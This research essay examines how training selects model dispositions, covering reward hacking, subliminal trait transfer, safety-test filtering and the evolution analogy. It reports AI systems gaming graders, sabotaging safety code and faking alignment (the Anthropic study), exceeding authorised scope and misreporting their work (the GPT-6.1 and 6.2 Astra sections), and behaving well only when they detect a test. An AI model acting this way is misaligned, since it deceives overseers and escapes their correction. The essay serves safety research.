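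Whether the model learned to switch depended on how common the hammer was in the games used for the first stage of training. When players followed two failures with the hammer in 1 of 23 cases, nine out of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning even cut the hammer's small starting probability by between a quarter and a half, because the model kept earning rewards with the key.

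The expected number of groups with at least one winning attempt that used the hammer predicted whether a run would learn the switch. The chance of learning it was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The number of groups matters more than the total number of successes because GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a second success in the same group adds little.

Suppose a new behaviour succeeds in 1% of attempts. About 4% of groups of four will contain a success, so a run needs roughly 890 groups, or 3,550 attempts, to expect 35 successful groups. With groups of 256, about 92% contain a success, so the run needs only 38 groups but about 9,700 attempts. The threshold of 35 comes from these small models, which had at most 85 million weights, and it shifted with the learning rate and the model's size. Nobody has shown that it holds for a commercial model.

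The experiment also shows that whether a behaviour is too rare to be learned depends on the length of training. With four to eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that all the earlier runs had missed, almost exactly the number predicted from the count. A developer who sees no sign of a rare way of cheating in a short run can't assume that it won't appear in a longer one.

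In most runs, the model also learned to switch tools on either all nine obstacles or none. It learned this for none of them in 138 of the 210 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points because the general habit of changing tools after failures had spread to that obstacle.

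### What released models gained

Studying released models shows what training has usually done, beyond what it can do in controlled worlds. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they came from, on physics and maths. All of the starting models already wrote out long chains of reasoning. Yang divided each change in first-attempt accuracy into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts. Yang subtracted the reverse cases from the third part so that chance successes would not count as new ability.

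When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from finishing within the limit, but nearly all the gain came from greater reliability if the starting model had enough room to finish. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five of these successes (3.5%) held up on further sampling or reading.

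Longer training may add new abilities. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project reported that its models kept learning to solve new problems in some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but plateaued in others. However, when Yang tested a later version, ProRL v2, on physics under the limit used in training, all of its gain came from finishing answers within that limit.

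There is some evidence, though slight, that reinforcement learning produces new features inside the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning in the first few saved versions of the model but a clear one by the end of training. Most of the features involved in reasoning were present from the start and only grew stronger. A newly detectable feature could also be an old ability that the model has begun to use in a new place.

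These results suggest that reinforcement learning on released reasoning models has mostly reweighted standing variation. They don't show that it is permanently limited to doing so, because cumulative selection can still bring rare combinations of habits within reach. Reweighting and novelty differ in degree, depending on how long training lasts, how varied the tasks are, and how often the first successes occur.

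### When cheating spreads

A harmful habit can spread in the same way as the useful habit of changing tools. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking on programming tasks. The researchers told a model about ways to exploit the graders, then trained it on tasks where those exploits worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing those tasks, for example by sabotaging code for safety research or pretending to share its developers' aims.

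Nobody had rewarded sabotage, so this was a correlated response. Strengthening the cheating probably also strengthened a wider disposition to dishonesty, because in the text the model had already learned from, people who cheat deliberately tend to be dishonest in other ways too.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions during training. When the instructions presented the exploit as acceptable, the model still learned to use it, but the wider misbehaviour fell sharply. Using a permitted exploit complies with the instructions, so reinforcing it does not necessarily reinforce a disposition to defy the developers.

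This result shows why reward alone doesn't determine which trait becomes stronger. The exploit earned the same reward under both sets of instructions, and GRPO would calculate the same advantages from the same pattern of successes and failures. But the internal process that led the model to the exploit differed, and the gradient update acts on that process. Someone who knew every score but not the instructions could not have predicted that the results would differ.

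The finding is reassuring because it offers an easy way to limit the spread, but also worrying because a small change in wording that nobody regards as important could make the spread worse. The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses and made sure that the model knew about them, so their results are better evidence of what happens once a model learns to cheat than of how often models discover cheating unaided.

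Recent models still cheat. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its estimate of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether it counted cheating attempts as successes or failures. The model must therefore have cheated often enough to affect the result. Current training evidently doesn't remove the behaviour, although the measurement can't show whether training caused it or what motive lies behind it.

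### Three motives, one score

At least three kinds of motive could explain cheating during training. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it writes one that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

- It may be seeking reward, or seeking to be the kind of model that training preserves. The cheat is a means to a high score.
- It may be a schemer, with some other long-term goal. It scores well so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact.
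- It may have a bundle of narrow habits, such as writing special cases for tests and telling users what they want to hear. None of these habits requires any thought about reward.

A model that seeks reward, a schemer and a bundle of habits can all produce the same program and get the same score. If they behave identically throughout training, no reward based on behaviour can separate them, but they may still act very differently after release. The model that seeks reward might tamper with whatever process it believes will judge it, while the schemer might disable oversight or influence the training of its successors. The bundle of habits would probably keep writing special cases in familiar settings but be much less likely to carry out a new and complicated plan.

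This argument is about what we can infer from the scores, and it doesn't imply that the three motives are equally likely. They may differ in how common they are at the start, how quickly they improve and how well they carry over between tasks. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates the first difference by showing that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try early on. Alice and Bob are an extreme case, because Alice and a character who answered everything would have earned the same reward under label A.

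Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) gives a reason to doubt that training with rewards naturally produces a system that wants rewards, an assumption Turner thinks people make too easily. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. If a model solved a maths problem by thinking about algebra, training strengthens the thinking about algebra. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they occur and contribute to behaviour that scores well.

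The experiments on rare behaviours support this point, since they show that high potential reward isn't enough for training to favour a behaviour that almost never occurs. But language models have read a lot about tests, graders and AI training, so they may well think about reward occasionally. The essay *Physics of RL* mentions cases in which such reasoning appeared in training without anyone deliberately introducing it. Turner's argument therefore shows that reward-seeking isn't inevitable, but not when it would develop.

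### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* addresses that question with a simple mathematical model. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, s their average reward and l the average reward of the others, then

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

The essay calls l the local skill, meaning methods that work on one kind of task without considering how the grader works. If a network controls p through a logit, ordinary gradient ascent changes that logit in proportion to p(1 − p)(s − l). If the model reasons about reward in 1% of attempts, with s = 0.8 and l = 0.5, the push towards reward-seeking is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003. If p were 50%, the push would be about 25 times as large.

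Meanwhile, the other 99% of attempts train the model's local skill. If l rises to 0.8 before reward-seeking has become common, reward-seeking loses its advantage and training stops favouring it. In a single environment, the outcome therefore depends on whether reward-seeking spreads faster than ordinary skill improves. Reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough.

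Training in many environments can change which behaviour is favoured. A trick for one programming task may be useless in another, but the habit of working out what the grader checks could help in both. Suppose a tenth of each update to this habit carries over to every other environment. With 101 similar environments, the habit grows eleven times as fast as it would with one, while skills that don't transfer improve no faster. In the essay's simulations, the less common reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to win. The relation was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

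The model predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, which experimenters could test. The prediction depends on the assumptions that reasoning about reward leads to higher scores on average and that it transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The model also assumes that when an AI improves at a task without thinking about reward, the improvement doesn't help it when it does think about reward. *Physics of RL* itself calls this last assumption unrealistic, and proposes training small language models in which researchers can set or measure each quantity.

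Commenters on the essay raise two further difficulties. First, reasoning about the grader takes time and may bring no benefit if the model needs the ordinary skill anyway. Second, many harmless skills, such as arithmetic and careful planning, are also useful in many environments. Varied training should favour these too, so it may produce a model with good general methods and little tendency to think about graders.

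Both the toy model and the argument about three motives treat a model's motives as products of selection during training, and leave out how the model might change them afterwards. A model that reflects on its conflicting habits might settle on an aim that none of those habits would have produced alone, and such deliberation could be the main source of AI motives. Culture may also matter, as it does for people, who get much of their motivation from ideas they pass to one another. Today's systems tend to accumulate errors over very long tasks, which limits both processes. With better memory and more communication between copies, a model's motives could keep changing during deployment, and its training scores would then predict them less well.

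## Selection and inheritance across separate training runs

Different motives can earn the same score in training, so developers also test finished models and decide which to keep. Selection then acts on whole training runs instead of on dispositions inside one network. A test may catch faults that the reward missed, but repeatedly using the same test could also favour the faults it can't catch. Whether that happens depends on what each new run inherits from earlier ones.

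### Filtering once and filtering repeatedly

Consider a hypothetical developer who trains 100 models with one recipe (the same data, code and settings), so that the runs differ only by chance. Ninety of the models are sound, and each has a 95% chance of passing a safety test. Eight have a fault that the test always catches, and two have a fault that it never catches. On average, 85.5 sound models pass, along with both models that have the hidden fault. The faulty share of those that pass is

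2 ÷ (85.5 + 2) = 2.3%

The test reduced the share of faulty models from 10% to 2.3%, but the share with the hidden fault rose slightly, from 2.0% to 2.3%. Most of that rise comes from removing the eight visibly faulty models, and the rest from wrongly rejecting a few sound ones.

If the developer deletes everything and trains another 100 models with the same recipe, 90 are again sound, eight have the visible fault and two have the hidden one. The test again leaves 2.3%. The fiftieth batch gives the same result as the first, because every batch starts from the same mixture.

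The result changes if the developer makes each new batch by copying the models that passed. After n rounds of testing and copying, the share with the hidden fault is

2 ÷ (2 + 90 × 0.95ⁿ)

| Rounds of testing | Share faulty, fresh runs each time | Share faulty, survivors copied each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 22.4% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 79.0% |

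Models with the hidden fault never fail the test, while sound models fail it one time in twenty, so each round raises the odds that a passing model has the fault by about 5%. The test itself therefore causes cumulative selection for the fault.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and don't estimate any real risk. They assume that the test never changes, that no new faults appear and that sound models fail at random. If the same 5% of sound models failed every time because of a harmless oddity, the first round would remove them all and the faulty share would stay at 2.3%. The figures are also averages, and with only two hidden-fault models in a hundred, the developer could easily eliminate both by chance when picking which survivors to copy.

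Whether a fault spreads depends most on how faithfully it is copied. If only 90% of the copies of a faulty model inherit the fault, the faulty group shrinks by 10% per round while the sound group shrinks by about 5%, so the fault becomes rarer. It spreads only if more than about 95% of copies inherit it. Copying a file of weights easily meets this standard, but other kinds of inheritance may not.

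### What later runs inherit

Developers usually make several finished models from one base model instead of training each from scratch. These models all inherit whatever is in the base, and deleting one of them does not fix a fault in the base.

The recipe can also carry information from run to run. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, treat the written description of an algorithm as the thing that evolves. Training is then a form of development, which turns the description into a working network much as an embryo grows from a genome. The weights correspond to the body, and later algorithms can still descend from the description after a developer deletes the model.

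Kaznatcheev and Kording treat the papers published each year at the main machine learning conferences as a generation. The algorithms in them vary, later papers reuse features of earlier ones, and some features spread while others disappear, so Lewontin's conditions seem to hold at the level of recipes. Researchers design new variants deliberately, but Kaznatcheev and Kording reply that variation among animals isn't simply random either, because development turns random genetic changes into a limited range of bodies. Their account is qualitative. They don't measure how heritable any feature is, and they admit that nobody has identified the equivalent of a gene, which isn't simply the code or the text of the paper.

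They want to explain why deep learning works so well, but recipes could carry faults in the same way. Suppose the developer revises the recipe to remove the eight visible faults. One revision cures all eight, while another cures four and turns the other four into faults that the test can't detect. With the better revision, 95.1% of models pass and 2.1% of those are faulty, compared with 95.3% and 6.3% for the worse one. A developer who compared only the pass rates would have no reason to avoid the worse recipe and might well build the next one on it.

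Traits can also pass between models through text, because developers often train new models on data that older models wrote. In distillation, they train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs, typically to get similar performance from a cheaper model. They can intervene by deleting any text that displays an unwanted trait before they train the student.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such filtering can fail, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a student, a copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without telling it anything about cats.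 When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before the training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students can inherit misalignment in the same way as a harmless taste for cats. If a model picks up a harmful disposition during development, the data it generates could pass the disposition to later models even after a filter has removed every visible trace.

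The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. The change that made the teacher favour cats also slightly changed which numbers it writes. The student can reproduce those numbers by changing in a similar direction, and it acquires the preference for cats as a correlated response. In a network with different original weights, reproducing the same numbers requires a different change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports part of this account with experiments showing that the student learns a direction in its internal activity aligned with the one that produces the teacher's bias.

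The signal can be concentrated in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare places where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. When the researchers left those tokens out of training, most of the transfer disappeared.

More recent experiments have weakened the condition that teacher and student share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small language models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers written by an unbiased model. The table shows their results for Pythia models with 160 million weights.

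| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians leave out runs with no clear transfer, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, a common origin makes a large difference, and sharing starting weights matters more than sharing data order. The gap was narrower in another model family, OLMo, where the median was 9.6 points within the same model and 2.5 points between models with different starting weights and training text. Transfer between models may be easier with other kinds of data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models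 is possible when the teacher answers questions on a broad range of subjects.

Reading the data more carefully might not reveal the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that followed the same frequencies, which removed any pattern from one number to the next. Even so, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions experiments in which hidden traits survived faithful paraphrasing of the teacher's text.

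There are also good reasons to doubt that the channel is reliable. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additions to them. The "rank" limits how many independent directions the additions can take. Nief and colleagues tried to transfer a preference for wolves to a student model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32, removing the standard instructions that had accompanied the training data cut the rate to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they conclude that it is a fragile product of LoRA.

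That conclusion now looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights. They also found it when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. With this method, training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% as much transfer as using 20,000. They point out that developers increasingly use this kind of distillation.

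The worked example depends on how faithfully a trait is passed on. Within the same Pythia model, 97% of runs showed some transfer, above the 95% threshold. But the example requires the fault to keep its full strength through fifty rounds, and a preference that weakens at each handover would fade. Between models with different origins, transfer through numbers is much too unreliable to sustain cumulative selection by itself. Hidden traits would therefore most plausibly persist in a lineage built on one base model.

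### Family trees of shared models

Long lineages of models already exist outside the laboratory. Developers publish models on the platform Hugging Face for others to use and modify, and they often record which model theirs came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models and used the recorded links to draw family trees. One tree starts from an IBM Granite model and contains 147 models over five generations. Some lines in the data are almost 40 generations long.

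They measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, short records of details such as a model's licence, languages and task. Their main measure counts the words two records share and gives more weight to rare words. They applied it to models that developers had made by further training and left out merged and compressed models.

Models from the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and close relatives usually resembled each other more than distant ones. This is heredity in the sense Lewontin's conditions require. Oddly, siblings (two models made from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child.

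Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child keeps 90% of its parent's traits and the rest change at random, two siblings match on only about 81%. For siblings to be more alike than parent and child, developers must be making similar changes to the same parent. Laufer and colleagues call these directed changes "drifts", although in biology drift means random change.

The traits changed in consistent directions. Licences differed between parent and child in 15% of cases, usually changing from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. Lists of supported languages became shorter and shifted towards English. A parent's description was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derived models had descriptions containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A model's task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a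 single ordering of tasks.

Laufer and colleagues interpret these trends as responses to environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products, but the trends alone are not evidence of selection. Changes between parent and child belong to the Price equation's transmission term, whereas selection requires models with a trait to have more descendants than models without it. If every developer who modifies a model shortens its language list, the average list gets shorter even if all models have the same number of descendants. Comparing the number of descendants of models with different licences, for example, would come closer to measuring selection.

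The study also provides little evidence about behaviour. Metadata consists of what developers write about a model, so two models with identical metadata could differ greatly in honesty. Siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same software, which filled in the same template. The family trees also leave out any relationship that developers didn't record, including training on another model's text. A tendency to deceive could be passed down quite differently from a licence or a list of languages.

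### How much runs from one recipe differ

The worked example assumed that some runs of a recipe turn out sound and others faulty. Without such differences, discarding runs would achieve nothing. There is little direct evidence on how much the behaviour of large language models varies when training runs differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

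Small models can turn out very differently across training runs. In the experiments with keys and hammers, models learned to change tools in some runs but not in others under the same conditions, so whether a model acquired a general disposition could depend on luck in finding early successes.

The Pythia results show that chance also affects how a network is organised. A signal that worked well within one model barely worked between two models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The models' behaviour may have differed less than their organisation, since two networks could store the same preference differently.

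Chance seems to matter less when models start from the same base. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the teacher's data affected the transfer of a preference much more than the seed used to train the student. If the same is true of other traits, ten runs from one base model on one dataset are closer to ten copies than to ten independent attempts. A developer who wants models that differ enough to choose between would have to vary the base or the data as well as the seed.

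### Discarding models and training against the test

When a model fails a safety test, a developer can discard it and train another, or add the test to the training objective so that failing lowers the score. The 2025 essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the two responses have different results even when the test is the same.

In the essay's example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, one that has the aims its developers intended. 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. If a developer tries 100 ideas, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models will pass. A developer who discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes therefore has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

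The essay puts the chance at only about 10% when the test is part of the training objective, the same as with no test. It assumes that for each misaligned model that fails the test, there is an equally misaligned model with similar weights that passes. Training can reach that second model in small steps, so it doesn't need to produce an aligned one. The essay concedes that the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave, whereas the 50% follows from the probabilities.

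A donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker could stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence. The first to succeed would probably speak French. If the donor instead advertised the sentence and the prize on a poster, people who spoke no French could look up the answer. Training against a test is like the poster because the model changes in response to the test. The training penalty acts on the same set of weights at every update, so small evasions can accumulate. Discarding acts only on finished models, and a rejected model passes nothing on unless the developer reuses part of it.

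The benefit of discarding models that fail a test depends heavily on the assumed numbers. In the essay's example, if only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several reasonably good, independent tests could improve the odds.

A commenter raises a more serious problem, which is that the training ideas probably don't succeed or fail independently. Alignment may turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so the final model will be aligned only 10% of the time. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, but if the first fails and the second passes, the chance falls to 10%. Runs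 that share a base and most of a recipe may be close to this case, so a developer who has already rejected several models should trust the next pass less.

In practice, developers also use test results to choose what to try next. The essay accepts that this can lead to models that suit the test, but says that experience in machine learning shows this is a much smaller problem than training on the test directly. One reason may be that a bare pass or fail gives the developer at most one bit of information, while a penalty influences every update. A developer who reads records of each failure and designs the next run to prevent those failures passes on much more information, so discarding models starts to resemble training them.

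The reply *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disputes the sharp division between tests used for training and tests used for checking. Ordinary training objectives already contain many partial measures of alignment. The reply suggests training on some measures and reserving others, because those left out of training determine how well developers can assess alignment afterwards. In the worked example, a test used to choose which models to copy is therefore no longer independent evidence about their descendants.

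### The rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

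Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also improved at completing complex tasks instead of stopping early. Rewards for finished work may have caused both the improvement and the fault by strengthening a disposition to push past obstacles, which would help a model finish its work but also lead it past limits set by users. This is a conjecture, and OpenAI said it would investigate what went wrong.

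The rejection kept the model from the public but didn't end its lineage. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will build later versions of GPT-6 from the same base model, using reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the fault arose in the final stages of training, dropping GPT-6.1 removes it, although a similar training process might produce it again. If the base model already tends towards the fault, every later version starts with the same tendency.

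The corrective training also turns a reason for rejection into a training target. That could remove the fault, but if OpenAI scores the behaviour with a test that is easy to evade, the model may learn to misreport its actions in ways the test misses, according to the essay on misalignment detectors. A separate test that influenced neither the training nor the choice of recipe would help distinguish the two outcomes.

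OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), states that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted in thezvi's newsletter, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This tendency resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1.

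The resemblance could come from a shared base model, or from similar rewards, which might produce the same habit in two models separately. OpenAI's stated plan makes a shared base likely, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not settle how the models are related. The comparison with GPT-6 also can't show whether the habit became weaker or stronger after GPT-6.1. Any such comparison is harder to interpret because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass every time, like the two models with the hidden fault in the worked example.

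## Human evolution as evidence about trained AI systems

A model can pass every test and still have motives that its developers never intended. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use human history to try to predict what such motives will be like. Evolution is the only process known to have produced a species with general intelligence, and most humans care about things other than spreading their genes. The comparison concerns dispositions inside a single network. Natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm, and human desires correspond to the trained model's motives.

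### The argument

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led their carriers to leave more descendants.
2. The humans it produced mostly want other things, such as tasty food, sex and company, which used to go together with leaving descendants.
3. When technology gave humans new options, they pursued what they wanted even where it no longer led to descendants.
4. AI training also favours systems for what they do, and developers plan to give trained systems many new options.
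5. Therefore, training an AI for a goal need not produce a system that wants that goal, and the difference may become obvious only when the system has new options.

Sugar is the standard example. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that early humans who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection produced this behavior by making sugar taste good. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares described this as a small difference in the training environment that became big after a technological upgrade.

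In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to...*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to an AI trained to paint a barn red. They suggest that the AI might like smooth arm movements, approving looks, bright colours or some mixture of these. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but a much more capable AI that liked bright colours might do something quite different from one that wanted approval.

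Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans don't simply want to reproduce, pointing out that people don't queue to donate sperm or eggs. They also ran an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offered, for one dollar, to give one of your chromosomes to each of a million children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents refused, and only 30% accepted when the price was $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having about 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the equivalent is about 43,500 children, which makes the refusals more striking. They warn against taking the poll too seriously, since the respondents followed Yudkowsky on Twitter and may have distrusted the superbeing.

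The first premise is open to dispute. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist notes that people usually say a farmer breeds cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows that give the most milk also leave the most calves. By the same standard, evolution selected humans for mating, hunting, finding allies and avoiding disease, and people still want to do most of those things. Described this way, the gap between what evolution selected and what humans want looks much smaller.

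Another objection, from *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, is that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to depart from. But gradient descent has no goals either, and the argument from evolution requires only a criterion that determines which variants succeed.

### What a genome can specify

Genes affect behaviour indirectly. They influence how a brain grows, how it learns and which sensations it finds rewarding, and the brain then acquires most of its knowledge and many of its desires from experience. A gradient update directly changes the weights that produced the behaviour. This difference remains even when mutations are tiny and selection provably follows a gradient, because that gradient describes the effect of changing genes, whereas training follows the effect of changing the network's own connections.

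The genome is also small. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits, and the whole genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. Since 750 megabytes is too little to record the strength of every connection in a human brain, the genome works more like a set of instructions for building one.

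Selection adds information to the genome slowly. If each couple has eight children and only the two with the best genes survive to reproduce, selection adds about log₂ 4 = 2 bits per generation. The mixing of parents' genes complicates this calculation, but Yudkowsky and Soares also estimate that human ancestors gained only a handful of bits per generation. By contrast, when a network learns to predict text, each batch of tokens produces a separate correction for each of its billions of weights.

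This contrast is much weaker for reinforcement learning than for text prediction. A checker that marks each answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit per answer. If it scored 64 answers to every question in DeepSeek's set of about 144,000, its marks would contain at most 1.2 megabytes of information. The algorithm still uses the marks to adjust every weight, but they contain very little information about how the model should reach its answers. In this respect, a reward is more like reproductive success than like a page of text.

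The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues that evolution rewarded only the final result, which left much room for odd drives that happened to produce it, whereas developers can supply as much feedback as they like. A model trained on billions of examples has much less room to differ from what they intended. The pessimist replies that developers then immediately subject the model to reinforcement learning. The optimist accepts this but thinks a little reinforcement learning is fairly safe if most of the model's abilities come from copying human reasoning. The optimist's argument therefore weakens as developers get more of a model's abilities from reinforcement learning.

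Evolution was also limited because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness. None of them could want to spread their genes, and selection can't favour a desire that no one has. Language models, however, are trained on text about honesty, helpfulness and the wishes of their developers, so further training has at least some chance of strengthening a concern for these things.

That explains why humans don't want copies of their DNA, but not why so many want only a few children, since early humans certainly knew what children were. Perhaps a stronger desire for children would have reduced fitness by leaving parents less time to feed each child or help their community. If so, the modest desire was close to what selection favoured at the time, and contraception later changed its consequences.

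### Training, or the design of training

A more basic objection is that the argument compares evolution with the wrong part of AI development. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution is closer to a search over ways of learning. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who expect it often cite how quickly human technology outpaced biological evolution.

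Pope attributes that speed to human culture, which let people pass on some of what they had learned. Without culture, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and selection makes only one small change to the species' mix of genes each generation. If a brain changes twice a second, it makes about 1.26 billion changes in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, and each change in the brain were worth no more than one step of evolution, culture would accumulate information over 100,000 times as fast as the genome did.

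Pope argues that AI development doesn't waste learning on a comparable scale, because developers use most of their computing power for one large training run and keep the result. Recreating the human case would mean running billions of learning steps inside each step of an outer search, without supervision, and then deleting what each learner had learned. Pope accepts that AI progress could still accelerate sharply if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he sees no reason to expect either process to follow the human pattern. He considers self-gathered data the riskier of the two, since repeatedly training a model on its own data could gradually lead it away from human values.

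He applies similar reasoning to motives. People today learn from modern rewards, such as ice cream and video games, from childhood, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs with the same recipe. The usual story instead treats humans as a single system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. A closer match to an AI that changes after release would be an adult forager who moved to a city and then abandoned everything they had valued before.

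This limits what the human case can show about a finished model, but a similar lesson applies to whole training runs. Evolution gave humans a built-in reward for sweetness, which worked well when sweet things were mostly fruit and honey. In a modern city, the same reward leads a child to want different and less healthy food. An AI developer could likewise write a reward that works in one set of training tasks and reuse it in another where it encourages something harmful. That would be a mistake in the design of the reward, which is a different problem from a model learning the wrong motive from a well-designed reward.

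Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, makes a similar comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He matches the human genome with the code that engineers write to train a model, just as Kaznatcheev and Kording matched genomes with recipes. The table shows his comparison beside the one in the evolution argument.

| In humans | In the evolution argument | In Byrnes's comparison |
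|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training algorithm | Engineers |
| Genome | Weights | Training code |
| Learning within a lifetime | No close match | Training |
| Adult human | Trained AI | Trained AI |

Byrnes says the evolution analogy has three ingredients: an automatic search finds the AI's inner workings, the search does most of the design, and what it finds is intelligent without further searching. He thought AGI was unlikely to combine all three, because people have always designed the learning algorithms and left the search to fill in the details. He also expected an AGI to keep learning as it worked, as people do. Language models have since become much more capable while mostly keeping their weights fixed in use, so the third ingredient now looks more realistic. His comparison of training to a human lifetime doesn't depend on that forecast.

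If childhood is the better comparison, there are billions of cases that researchers can observe today, instead of one in the past. People's values usually have a recognisable connection to what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up with a beloved dog is unlikely to want a world without dogs, even if given enormous power. But people don't simply want reward itself. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a member of their family. Like evolution, human learning shows that rewards and motives can differ, but it suggests the difference may be milder and easier to predict.

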